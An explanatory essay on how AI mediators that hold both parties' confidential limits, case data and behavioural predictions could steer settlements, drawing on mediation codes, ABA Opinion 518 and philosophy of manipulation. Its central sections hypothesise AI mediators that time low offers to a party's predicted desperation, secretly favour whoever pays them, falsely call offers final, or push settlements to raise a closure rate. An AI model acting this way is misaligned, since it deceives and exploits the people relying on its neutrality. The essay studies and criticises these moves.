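# Manipulation by AI mediators that know more than the parties

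## What an AI mediator does and what it knows

In mediation, a third person helps people in a dispute reach an agreement but cannot decide the matter for them. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty on enforcing mediated settlements across borders, defines the mediator as "lacking the authority to impose a solution". If the talks fail, the mediation ends in an impasse and the dispute usually goes to court or arbitration.

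An AI mediator is an AI system that helps two or more parties reach an agreement that they remain free to refuse. A party is a person or organisation that the agreement would bind. The payer is whoever deploys, pays for or instructs the mediator. This can be one of the parties or an outsider, such as a court or a mediation firm.

Being free to refuse an offer gives a party only limited protection, because they can judge the offer only against what they know. An AI mediator may know both sides' confidential limits, have a good estimate of what a court would do, and predict how each person will react to a given figure. With this knowledge, it can shift the result a long way even though everyone signs freely. It is hard to say when such a shift is unacceptable, and hardest when one side has paid for the mediator.

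### Mediation and its neighbours

In arbitration, as in mediation, a neutral third person hears both sides, but the arbitrator decides the outcome. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of both services, released an AI Arbitrator in 2025 for two-party construction disputes that turn on documents alone. According to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026), the AAA trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases. The parties submit their claims and evidence and check the system's summaries, and the system drafts an award. A human arbitrator then revises the draft where needed, signs it and issues it, a step the AAA calls central in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*. The award binds both sides, who consent beforehand by agreeing to use the tool. Parties have been slow to agree, which is partly why the system had yet to produce its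 first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

The arbitrator has more power than a mediator, but in one respect it also has a better safeguard. The AAA explains in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the draft award cites the record. A losing party can therefore read why it lost, whereas a mediator can propose a number without giving reasons.

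Other tools advise only one party. The AAA's Resolution Simulator takes one party's submission and returns a simulated, non-binding decision to help that party plan. Reso, a New Zealand product that Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR*, assesses workplace disputes for HR and management teams and suggests how they might respond. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, mention an earlier coaching system that suggested tactics to sellers as they bargained and raised their profits by nearly 60%, presumably at the buyers' expense. A system that negotiates for one party goes further and makes the offers itself.

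Such tools openly take one side, and the other side knows not to reveal its limits to them. People tell a mediator things they would never tell an opponent's adviser because they believe the mediator is neutral, so a tool's role matters more than its label. The treaty definition applies "irrespective of the expression used", and the same approach makes sense for software. If a retailer's "resolution assistant" talks to the customer and to the retailer's own claims staff, then suggests terms to both, it is an AI mediator.

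### Who runs these systems in 2026

Most AI in dispute resolution does simpler work than mediating. The February lecture slides *AI and Online Dispute Resolution* (Rule, 2026) list intake, scheduling, document management, payments and "assisted negotiation" as tasks AI can do today. They list case evaluation, estimating where a deal is possible and automated negotiation as future capabilities.

The larger institutions fit that picture. In May the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a tool that drafts agreements to enter mediation. Its competitor JAMS offers AI transcription, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. A commercial tribunal in Guangxi, in southern China, is turning to AI to identify the foreign law that applies to a case, according to China Services Info's *Guangxi's courts bank on mediation*. *The Roles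 AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, mentions Australia's amica, which goes further and supports the negotiation itself between divorcing couples.

Systems that run a whole mediation come mainly from small private companies. The best documented is Adri, from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) reports that the company released a beta version in March 2025 and a rebuilt one in January 2026, at a base price of $299 per mediation, and that its founder, Renee Jackson, recommends it for two-party disputes under $25,000. Dyspute.ai first sold to consumers but now sells to mediation providers, who invite the parties in and decide whether to intervene. Its pilots were only beginning to yield real case data when Jackson was interviewed for *Meet Adri*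 in the AAA's Mediation Magazine, and she did not expect courts to be "the guinea pigs".

Some people will encounter Adri without seeking it out. 9to5 Docs, which supplies legal documents to startups, has made Dyspute.ai the default mediator in its agreements that contain dispute clauses. If mediation fails, the dispute goes to arbitration at another company, New Era ADR. Anyone who signs one of these agreements has agreed to a mediator before any dispute arises.

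Newer entrants include Dallas-based EasySettle.ai, which CodeX TechIndex's *EasySettle.ai* lists as an active platform for organising evidence, exchanging responses and drawing up settlements in small-claims-type disputes. *Plentisoft* (2026), a press release of 4 December, announced Resolution.inc's platform, on which businesses, their customers and AI agents can settle disputes by agreement and mediation. The parties' representatives on that platform may also be software.

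### One dispute from intake to signature

Adri's process shows what an AI mediator learns during a mediation. The public accounts of Adri are based on interviews with its maker, Jackson, so they describe the product from Jackson's point of view.

Adri begins with a private chat with each party, asking what happened, what the key dates and documents are, and what a resolution would look like. A party can also upload a demand letter or a mediation brief. Mediators call a private exchange with one party a caucus. Human mediators rely on caucuses too, often after receiving written briefs from the lawyers, as Ware (2015) notes in *Private Caucuses with Mediators*. In *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy studied 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York and found that disputants showed less direct hostility in caucus than in joint sessions, gave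 more information and proposed more new alternatives.

A human mediator holds a caucus, or private meeting, with one party while the other waits. Adri can hold both caucuses at once and never has to end either. By the end of intake, it has each party's account of the dispute and their goals. If a party has been candid, Adri also has a fair idea of what that party would settle for.

Adri then writes a summary of each chat, which the party can revise before the other side sees it. The system has both the original chat and the revised summary, and the differences between them can show what a party wants to hide. For example, a tenant who deletes a line about needing the deposit back by Friday reveals that the deadline is a weakness.

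Adri then makes the first settlement proposal, before either side has made an offer. Jackson's reason is that parties waste time manoeuvring over who should make the first offer. The proposal is not binding, but it sets the number where bargaining starts, and Adri chooses that number after hearing both sides in private.

Both parties vote on the proposal. Each can see how the other voted, but their reasons go to Adri as confidential feedback. The system can learn most at this stage. A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept before walking away, and an honest vote on a sum of money shows whether that value is above or below the sum. If a claimant turns down $60,000 but would take $75,000, the limit is somewhere in between, and feedback such as "I could live with seventy" reveals it. A party may reject a good offer to look tough, which makes its limit harder to infer, but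 the process allows up to 15 proposals over seven days, so the system has many chances to correct its estimate.

The parties can also make offers directly to each other. If a draft is hostile, Adri tones it down but keeps the factual content, so the recipient reads the calmer version while the system has the original. The platform also records delays and can alert the provider when a party has not engaged for three days. Response times are useful information in a negotiation, because someone who answers every proposal within minutes may be in a hurry to settle.

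If both sides accept, the platform generates a settlement agreement, the parties sign it electronically, and payment can go through the same site. The provider that runs the case may watch throughout, on a dashboard with the intake chats, the votes, the private feedback and the points where a party stalled. In Jackson's words, overseers "can see literally everything". This access is a safeguard when the provider is neutral, but a provider with a stake in the outcome would be reading the other side's confidences.

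### Four sources of informational advantage

A mediator's informational advantage is what it knows or can predict that a party neither knows nor can predict. This advantage has four sources, and a system may have only some of them.

**Confidences from both sides.** Each party knows the worst deal it would accept and can only guess at the other's limit, but the mediator may know both. This is not improper in itself, and much of mediation's usefulness seems to depend on it. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, which combines a game-theoretic model with a statistical analysis of conflicts, concludes that mediators are effective mainly because they can supply critical information about the disputants' reservation points. An AI mediator that learned no secrets would be safer but much less helpful. However, a party cannot check how the mediator uses the other side's confidences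 without breaching their confidentiality.

**Outside data.** A system can draw on past cases to estimate what a court would do or where similar disputes settled. The AAA's arbitrator can draw on the AAA's 1,500 construction cases. Adri works only from the case file, without legal analysis or internet searches. Jackson told Mediation Magazine that providers have asked for a score of how strong a claim is, and that she is wary of building one because a party might rely on it too heavily.

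The demand is easy to understand, because rough forecasts already looked feasible by early 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* reports a practitioner's test of a general-purpose model on twelve anonymised disputes. Prompted step by step, the model summarised the papers, listed the possible results at trial, gave each a probability, worked out the expected value and suggested a settlement. Its figure came within 10% of the real settlement in all twelve disputes. The sample is small, and the practitioner had refined the prompts carefully but doesn't say whether the same disputes guided that work. But the model had no special training and no access to either side's private limits, and models have improved a great deal since.

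This advantage is usually greater over one party than the other. An insurer that has handled thousands of similar claims can check the mediator's forecast against its own files, but an injured cyclist with one claim has no past cases to compare it with.

**Predictions of how a person will react.** Bergen and Kraus built a system to prepare people for mediation. One module reads the conversation and estimates 11 things about the person, including what they care about most, their emotional state and whether they lean towards cooperation or competition. A second module uses those estimates to decide how to talk to them. In a test with 38 students preparing for a quarrel between roommates, the first module's estimates had an average error (root mean square) of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators, after conversations of eight to ten minutes. The system used GPT-4o, an old model by late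 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

A mediator can know a party's priorities without knowing whether they will accept a particular offer. The Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground on political questions that Bergen and Kraus also discuss, comes closer to predicting this. It drafts several group statements and ranks them by how much it predicts each person will like them. A mediator that did the same with settlement offers would have a forecast of each party's vote. It might then know something about a party that the party doesn't, since few people could say in advance which wording would make them give way.

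**Greater skill at finding terms.** Disputes often involve more than money. In the experiment behind *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), the parties could also bargain over formal apologies, and the mediator could read both sides' stated preferences. If an apology matters greatly to one party and the other doesn't much mind giving one, trading it for money leaves both better off. The value created by trading issues that the parties weigh differently is called joint gain. A system that can compare thousands of packages may find trades that the parties would miss even if they had all the same facts.

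This is the least troubling of the four, since a party can judge from its own preferences whether a proposed trade is an improvement. But it cannot see the trades the system passed over, some of which may have been better for that party and worse for the other.

### A dispute worth $100,000

A simple money dispute shows what such knowledge is worth. A claimant sues for $100,000. Both sides think the claimant has an 80% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000, which the winner cannot recover from the loser. On average, then, a trial leaves the claimant with

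0.8 × $100,000 − $10,000 = $70,000

and costs the respondent

0.8 × $100,000 + $10,000 = $90,000.

These are the two reservation values. The claimant does better by settling for anything above $70,000, and the respondent does better by paying anything below $90,000. The settlements that both prefer to no agreement, from $70,000 to $90,000, make up the bargaining range. The range is $20,000 wide, which is the sum of the two trial costs, so the parties are dividing the money they save by staying out of court.

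These figures assume that both sides care only about the average result. A claimant who dreads ending up with nothing might take less than $70,000, and a respondent who fears encouraging other claims might refuse to pay as much as $90,000. The range can also disappear. If the claimant put the claimant's chance of winning at 95% and the respondent put it at 70%, the claimant would accept no less than $85,000 and the respondent would pay at most $80,000, so they would not settle.

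In the original dispute, the two sides agree about the odds, but neither knows it. Each has told its estimate and its limit only to the mediator, which can propose $72,000 or $88,000. Both sides would accept either figure rather than go to trial.

| Proposal | Claimant's gain over trial | Respondent's saving over trial |
|---|---|---|
| $72,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| $80,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
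| $88,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 |

Whichever proposal it picks, the mediator can truthfully tell both parties that the proposal is better for them than going to trial, without misstating the law, the odds or the other side's position. But its choice determines which party gets $16,000, and neither party sees it make that choice.

The respondent could turn down $88,000 and hold out for less, and a shrewd one might, but it would be guessing. The figure is $2,000 better than trial and comes from a mediator the respondent believes is neutral, and the respondent has no way to tell that the claimant would have taken $72,000. A claimant who hears only the lower figure is in the same position.

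The usual kind of accuracy test would not expose the choice either. If a forecast has to fall within 10% of the real settlement, any figure from $72,000 to $88,000 passes when the settlement is $80,000, so a mediator could favour the same side every time and still pass.

A human mediator who has heard both limits can do all of this too, but an AI mediator can make the same choice in every case it handles. Nobody could infer much from one settlement at $88,000, but a thousand settlements near the top of their ranges would be evidence of a pattern. Steering is any systematic shift in the outcome that the mediator causes, and manipulation is illegitimate steering. Neither proposal required a false statement, so honesty alone cannot distinguish manipulation from legitimate steering.

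## How to tell legitimate influence from manipulation

Human mediators also steer negotiations. They choose the order of topics, decide when to suggest a figure, and repeat one side's message in gentler words. Mediators have argued for decades about which of these moves are fair, and have turned some of their answers into written rules. These rules were written for human mediators, but most depend on what the parties believe and can find out, so they apply fairly well to AI mediators.

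### What the profession's rules require

One of the most prominent American codes is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted in 2005. It has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it, though its drafters warned that it might come to define the standard of care.

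The code begins with self-determination, the principle that each party should make "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". A mediator must not undermine this to get a higher settlement rate or a bigger fee, or because of outside pressure, including from the organisation that provides the mediation. A company that tunes an AI mediator to settle as many cases as possible, so that it can advertise the settlement rate, comes close to doing what this rule forbids.

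The code states that a mediator cannot personally make sure that every choice is informed. Few people would say that the parties in the $100,000 dispute cannot give valid consent merely because neither knows the other's limit. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) go further than the code by treating informed decision-making as a separate duty. A family mediator must structure the process so that the parties have access to enough information to decide, tell them that they can refuse any proposal, including the mediator's own, and never pressure them to settle. The mediator should also offer them time to reflect before they sign.

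The Model Standards define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice. Mediators must also avoid conduct that looks partial, and must withdraw if they can no longer act impartially.

A mediator must disclose anything that could reasonably raise a question about their impartiality, and may then continue if all the parties agree. But if a conflict of interest might reasonably seem to undermine the integrity of the mediation, the mediator must withdraw even if everyone wants to continue. Unequal fees are acceptable as long as they don't affect the mediator's impartiality, but a mediator should avoid fees that depend on the result or the size of the settlement.

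Two further rules matter for a mediator that hears both sides in private. It must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact, and it must not pass on what a party told it in caucus, "directly or indirectly", without that party's consent. The word "indirectly" is hard to apply because a proposal can reveal what a party said. Suppose a claimant confides that $70,000 is the least they would accept, and the mediator proposes $72,000. A respondent who suspects that proposals follow the parties' limits learns something about the claimant's limit. A strict reading would forbid most proposals that draw on what the mediator heard in caucus, and mediators evidently don't read the rule that way.

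### Why a mediator may not bluff

Lawyers who negotiate for a client have some freedom to bluff. The ABA's model rules forbid them from making false statements of material fact, but under an official comment, statements about what a client would settle for don't usually count as material fact, by convention. For example, a respondent's lawyer can say the client's limit is $75,000 when the client would pay $90,000.

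A lawyer who mediates may not do the same. The American Bar Association's ethics committee set out this position in October 2025 in Formal Opinion 518, *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications*. The notice *ABA Issues Formal Opinion* describes the ban as covering deception about the parties' bottom lines "or about anything else". The committee gives the example of a mediator who tells one side that an offer is the best the other side will make, knowing that this is false.

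The committee reasoned that people expect an opponent's lawyer to exaggerate, so they discount what the lawyer says. They have no similar reason to be on guard against a mediator who has just explained that they are neutral, so the same false statement does more damage when a mediator makes it. This was a change from 2006, when the ABA said in a footnote that the general rule against dishonesty should not hold mediators to a stricter standard than advocates.

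A mediator may still relay one party's bluff to the other. If the respondent's lawyer calls $75,000 final, the mediator can report that the lawyer called it final. But a mediator who knows about the $90,000 cannot add "and I believe them". *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026) describes such relaying as carrying a party's "dirty water" without vouching for it.

JAMS's *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation* notes that ABA opinions are persuasive guidance, not binding law. This opinion also addresses only lawyers, not AI systems. But its reasoning depends little on whether the mediator is a lawyer. If a party believes an AI mediator because it is labeled "neutral", a false statement misleads that party just as a human mediator's would.

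But a ban on deception does not settle the $100,000 dispute, where the mediator could favour either side without a false statement.

### Two questions from Coben and Love

Coben and Love (2010), in *Trick or Treat*, start by admitting that everything a good mediator does is manipulative in one sense of the word, because it handles people with skill. They object to manipulation in the other common sense, which is influencing people by unfair contrivance. To separate the two, they ask two questions about any move:

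- Does it support self-determination, by helping a party understand what is at stake, what the other side is saying, what the options are and how a proposal relates to the party's own interests?
- Is it consistent with the integrity of the mediator and the process, meaning that it isn't tricky or devious?

Secrecy counts against a move under the second question, and so does any effect that would be stronger on a party new to mediation than on one who mediates often.

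Coben and Love give an example from a commercial case mediated by Margaret Shaw. During a break, the plaintiff mentioned having trouble paying the mortgage. When the talks neared impasse, Shaw reminded the plaintiff that the sum on offer would pay off the mortgage. They approve of the reminder. Shaw used personal information, but it was true, it mattered to the decision, and the plaintiff could weigh it.

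They are much less comfortable with silence used to pressure someone. A mediator who knows that silence makes people talk might use long pauses with everyone. Another might notice that only the "stubborn" party can't bear them, and pause for that person alone. This can become devious, they think, because it pressures one party into a particular move. A system that estimates each party's temperament could find a similar weakness in everyone it deals with.

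In their third case, a mediator privately congratulates both sides on a good deal so that they won't regret it later, while believing that only one side got one. The statement is false, and it comes after the bargaining is over, when a party might still have second thoughts. A chatbot could do this thousands of times with a congratulatory closing message.

Many mediators learn in training to present one party's idea to the other as the mediator's own, because people tend to undervalue an idea when their opponent suggested it. Coben and Love would instead ask the party openly whether the idea would look better coming from the mediator, or raise it as a hypothetical without attributing it to anyone. They think being open about a technique need not make it less effective. Waldman thinks that after Opinion 518, even small evasions about whose idea it was need more thought than mediators used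 to give them.

The two questions work well for sorting tactics but are less helpful for judging a proposed settlement amount. Proposing $88,000 isn't a trick in any ordinary sense, and the respondent understands that it beats going to trial.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what all manipulation has in common. The accounts most relevant here define it either as hidden influence or as influence that bypasses or damages a person's reasoning.

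*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This captures what seems wrong when a mediator always proposes figures near one party's limit, since the other party cannot see that the mediator is choosing to do so.

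Plenty of manipulation happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as examples that a victim can hardly fail to notice. A mediator that sends a tired claimant a reminder every hour is also applying pressure openly. Mediation also involves a good deal of hidden influence that is acceptable. A mediator who has promised to keep both sides' limits secret will use them to make proposals, though neither side can see the other's limit, and the parties often benefit from that secrecy.

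**Bypassing reason.** On a second account, manipulation changes what people do without engaging their judgement. The standard example is a subliminal message. Coben and Love imagine a mediator whose slide show of calm seascapes flashes a half-second appeal to generosity, and they reject the tactic. But few real tactics bypass reason so completely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A definition this strict would therefore exclude most of them. It would also exclude the $72,000 proposal, because a claimant who accepts it for being worth $2,000 more than a trial has reasoned correctly from everything they know.

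**Corrupting reason.** A related view treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to make people believe, want or feel something that violates what the manipulator regards as the proper standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. One example is exaggerating the horrors of a trial. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails where it matters most. The account is also hard to apply to an AI mediator, because it is unclear whether software regards anything as a proper standard.

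*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives can be examined without settling what a machine intends. If a system's reward depends on what people do, and it can easily influence them, it will often have an incentive to change them. A mediator trained to maximise settlements is rewarded when both parties sign, whether they signed because the terms suited them or because they were worn out.

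Recent work on language models tends to combine these ideas. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often works covertly or through emotional and cognitive weaknesses.

Influence that can't be avoided is excusable when it is accidental, but not when someone exploits it. An AI mediator's maker might well use a common defence of subtle influence, which is that somebody has to choose an order for the options and a wording for the risks, so choosing deliberately cannot be wrong. For example, a surgeon must quote either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and patients react differently to the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this defence with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle Jones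 to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

### Where mediators disagree

**Can a mediator be neutral at all?** An exchange in the *Vermont Law Review* still frames this question. One of its papers, *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (Susskind, 1981), examines three American disputes: a dam in Washington State, a Massachusetts power plant's switch from oil to coal, and a water project near Denver, where the mediator was a congressman. All three mediators had personal views about what the agreement should contain, worked behind the scenes to build it, and were willing to use the momentum of the talks to pressure holdouts. They kept the parties' trust, but they were not neutral in the usual sense.

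Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that neutrality is what makes someone a mediator and is also the source of a mediator's power, because parties confide in a neutral. They would be foolish to confide in the congressman in this case, who had publicly backed one side's position before the talks began. Stulberg asked whether a mediator who favours an outcome will honour confidences, and whether they will arrange the agenda to produce that outcome or schedule meetings at times that keep awkward parties away. Anyone auditing an AI mediator could begin with these questions.

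Stulberg thought a mediator could be neutral without being passive. He called the mediator an "agent of reality", who tells a party candidly that the other side will never agree to a demand. He and Susskind both describe mediators who affect results, but they disagree about whether a mediator may prefer a particular result. Day-to-day practice may not meet either one's standard. In *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial*, Coben (2014) describes mediation of court cases as driven above all by settlement, with mediators actively persuading the parties to see things as the mediators and lawyers do.

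A mediator who makes proposals can be neutral between the parties by following a rule that favours neither of them. It can't be neutral in the stricter sense of having no effect on the terms, especially if it knows both parties' limits.

**May a mediator judge the merits?** Facilitative mediators help the parties talk without giving their own opinions, while evaluative mediators assess the merits and may predict how a court would rule. According to *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators (2005)*, a law review note named after the code it discusses, the code's drafters reworded their definition of mediation partly in response to the debate over whether mediators should evaluate.

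Waldman shows that official opinion has become more accepting of mediators giving their views. In 1999 North Carolina's courts told mediators never to express an opinion for or against a proposal, but the state now allows a mediator to give one as a last resort if a party asks. Florida lets mediators point out possible outcomes and discuss the merits, but not predict how the judge assigned to the case will rule. Under Opinion 518, a lawyer-mediator may say how a tribunal is likely to decide, but may not tell a party that a settlement is therefore in their best interest.

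Waldman doubts that this last distinction makes much difference. A mediator could say that damages will probably fall between $250,000 and $500,000, but could not add that the party should therefore take the $400,000 on offer. Since the opinion also lets mediators give truthful information that makes the answer obvious, the ban may only stop them from stating the advice outright. She also dislikes the idea behind it, that a mediator's job is to get a dispute settled whether or not settling serves the parties' interests. She had always thought the job was to leave both parties better off.

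A forecast's influence matters more when the mediator is an AI, because someone who has read no cases may give great weight to a system that has read thousands. The forecast can still be legitimate if the system is honest about its uncertainty and both parties can get the forecast on the same terms. A strict facilitator would disagree and keep the system's opinion out of the mediation entirely.

Susskind thought that environmental mediators should answer for unfair results. He wanted them to worry about groups that weren't represented, joint gains that the parties had missed, effects on outsiders, and the precedents an agreement sets. He observed that the agreement near Denver might lead to severe water shortages, and that the people who used and paid for the water had no chance to choose anyone to represent them.

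Stulberg answered that, in practice, a mediator could guarantee the best possible deal only by considering every technical solution and learning the preferences of everyone affected. More importantly, he questioned the mediator's authority to insist on the best outcome when the parties wanted one they could both live with. Susskind's mediator could announce these aims at the start. Stulberg accepted that this would be honest, but thought the parties would then be hiring an expert rather than a mediator.

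Software has weakened the practical objection, since a system can compare far more packages than a person could, but it has not weakened the objection about authority.

Stulberg thought there were limits to what a mediator had to help with. If an employer and a union agreed on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, the mediator should press them on whether it was lawful, defensible as a general principle and in their own interests. If they persisted, the mediator could withdraw, acting as a moral person rather than as a mediator. An AI system has no obvious equivalent of that private conscience, so whoever runs it has to decide in advance when it will stop. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts offers one possible rule, which is to suspend or end a mediation when the parties are about to make an agreement the mediator reasonably believes to be unconscionable or unsafe.

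Evidence of manipulation has to come from what the mediator did, because a lopsided agreement can have other causes. One party may have had the better case, or the other may have cared less about the money.

### A working test

The rules and the theories overlap enough to support a practical test. Steering is manipulation if the answer to any of these questions is no:

1. Is everything that the mediator states or implies true, as far as the system and the people who run it know?
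2. Does the move leave the party able to judge the proposal against its own interests, without relying on tiredness, fear, haste or a known error of judgement?
3. Does the mediator follow the same rule with both parties, whichever of them is the claimant, the regular customer or the payer?
4. Would both parties still have agreed to the mediation if someone had plainly explained beforehand how the mediator makes such moves?

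The fourth question is about the mediator's method, not what the mediator has learned. A mediator can tell both sides at the start that it will never reveal either side's limit, and most people would accept that. The question also covers what the parties would have agreed to if they had understood the method. A startup does not approve a mediator's method just by signing a standard contract that includes a default AI mediator.

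The test depends on what the system and its operators know, not on what they intend. Some people will object to this, because in ordinary speech manipulation is deliberate. If a forecast runs too low for claimants and nobody has noticed, the forecast is defective. Once the provider has noticed and left it uncorrected, the mediator is telling claimants something the provider knows to be false.

### Six moves

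**Falsely calling an offer final.** Suppose the respondent offers $75,000 and the mediator knows they would pay $90,000. If the mediator tells the claimant that $75,000 is the most they will get, it fails the first question. Few mediators would now defend this openly, although the ABA's view was more lenient until 2025.

The mediator faces a harder problem when the claimant asks, "Is that really their best?" If the other side would offer more, the mediator can't answer without lying or betraying a confidence, so it has to decline. It also has to decline when the offer is final. If it confirmed final offers and declined to comment on others, the claimant would know to hold out for more whenever it declined.

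**Claiming neutrality while serving a payer.** A mediator serves the payer when its instructions, training or choice of proposals favour the payer's interests. Payment alone doesn't make it partial, and the Model Standards allow the parties to pay unequal fees. A mediator that serves the payer but calls itself neutral fails the first question, and probably the fourth, since the other party would be unlikely to have confided in it had they known.

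It is less clear what disclosure can fix. Susskind was willing to accept a mediator who was open about their commitments, whereas Stulberg would have said that such a person was not mediating. Whoever pays for the mediator might also favour neither party and simply want the case closed, as a busy court might. Pushing people to settle for the sake of the closure rate is impartial, but it still violates their self-determination.

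**Timing a proposal to a predicted moment of weakness.** Suppose a tenant needs a deposit back by Friday, and the mediator holds back a low proposal until late Thursday because it predicts that the tenant will give in then. Even if every word of the proposal is true, it fails the second question, because the delay serves only to exploit the tenant's desperation and no tenant would have agreed to it beforehand. *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites a commercial parallel, the report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless".

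The boundary is disputed because real deadlines are relevant to decisions. Telling the tenant on Monday that one of the options would pay out by Friday is useful, much like Shaw's reminder about the mortgage. Waiting for a furious party to calm down is useful too. One test is whether the party would be as likely to accept the proposal after a good night's sleep. If the system predicts that they wouldn't, and chose the time for that reason, it is exploiting weakness.

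**Reality-testing only one side.** In reality-testing, a mediator asks a party hard questions about the weak points of its case. In the version of the $100,000 dispute with no bargaining range, the claimant puts its chance of winning at 95%, and the defendant puts the claimant's chance at 70%. The mediator's honest estimate is 80%, so both parties are too optimistic. Suppose either party would believe this estimate if it heard it.

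| Who hears the estimate | Bargaining range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant only | $70,000 to $80,000 | $75,000 |
| Respondent only | $85,000 to $90,000 | $87,500 |
| Both | $70,000 to $90,000 | $80,000 |

The mediator can move the midpoint by $12,500 without saying anything untrue, by choosing whom to correct. It fails the third question if both parties are wrong and it corrects only one. When only one is wrong, correcting that party is fair if the mediator would have done the same for the other. Mediators who reject evaluation would object to all three rows. Others will ask how much extra help to give a party with no lawyer, who may need more explanation than an opponent with a legal department. Explaining more to one side can be consistent with a single rule, if the rule is that both should understand the same things.

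A mediator that lists options has to put one of them first. It passes the test if it orders them randomly or by a stated criterion, such as the largest joint gain first. It fails the third and fourth questions if it chooses an order because that order makes people more likely to pick what the payer wants, for the same reason that Jones may not push a rival off the train.

The contested case is a mediator that lists first whichever option it predicts both parties will accept, and does so openly with both. Coben and Love tolerate careful framing when a mediator uses it on both sides, partly because it can correct for the distortions that conflict produces, but they worry that experienced parties are less susceptible to it. The same ordering could help the parties by saving them from reading ten hopeless proposals and also work mainly because they don't read to the end of the list, which would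 count against it under the second question.

**Choosing one point in the range.** This is the most contested of the six verdicts. The mediator Jeff Kichaven has argued that after Opinion 518 a mediator's proposal is neutral only if it falls exactly halfway between the parties' positions. Norman Feit disagrees in the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*. He argues that a mediator cannot know how each side truly values the case, so a proposal is only a guess at a number that both might accept for their own reasons. Feit advises putting the proposal in writing, with a statement that it expresses no view of what the case is worth.

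Feit is right that the halfway point between two offers is not inherently fair. Suppose the claimant is asking for $95,000 and the respondent is offering $55,000. Halfway is $75,000, which gives the claimant $5,000 more than a trial would and saves the respondent $15,000. The respondent does better only because its opening offer was more extreme. Splitting the true bargaining range, $70,000 to $90,000, gives $80,000 and an equal gain, but a claimant can move that midpoint to $85,000 by telling the mediator that their limit is $80,000 when it is really $70,000.

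Feit's defence, however, depends on the mediator's ignorance. An AI mediator that has learned both limits knows the parties would accept $72,000, $80,000 or $88,000, so "a number both might accept" doesn't explain why it picked one of them. Only the rule it followed can explain that. Parties could reasonably agree in advance to an equal split of the gain or a random point in the range, but a claimant would not agree to a rule of proposing the lowest figure claimants will accept. Nobody can tell from a single proposal which rule produced it, so anyone commissioning such a system should ask its maker to write the rule down. If the maker can say only that the model uses its judgement, the parties have no rule to consent to, and the buyer has no grounds for calling the proposals neutral.

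## How far a better informed mediator can move a settlement

A mediator can influence a settlement without choosing the amount. If the respondent's offer is fixed, the claimant only has to decide whether to accept it, and that decision depends on what the mediator says about the case. A claimant who knows the mediator's method and reasons correctly does no worse on average than with no mediator, but the respondent can still gain a good deal. A claimant who misjudges the method can do much worse.

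### Persuading someone who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard account of this kind of influence. An informed sender wants an uninformed receiver to act in a certain way. The receiver starts with a prior belief, the probability they give to each possible state of the facts. The sender commits in advance to a signal rule, which fixes what it will say in each state, sometimes by a random draw. The receiver knows the rule, hears the message, uses Bayes's theorem to reach a posterior belief, and acts on it.

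"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts only the 30% who are guilty.

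The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees an incriminating result knows that the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and convicts. This produces 60 convictions, half of them of innocent people. The judge makes no error of reasoning, and knows throughout that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

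By Bayes's theorem, the posterior beliefs must average out to the prior. Here the judge is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on the sender, who can produce any spread of beliefs with the right average by choosing a suitable signal rule.

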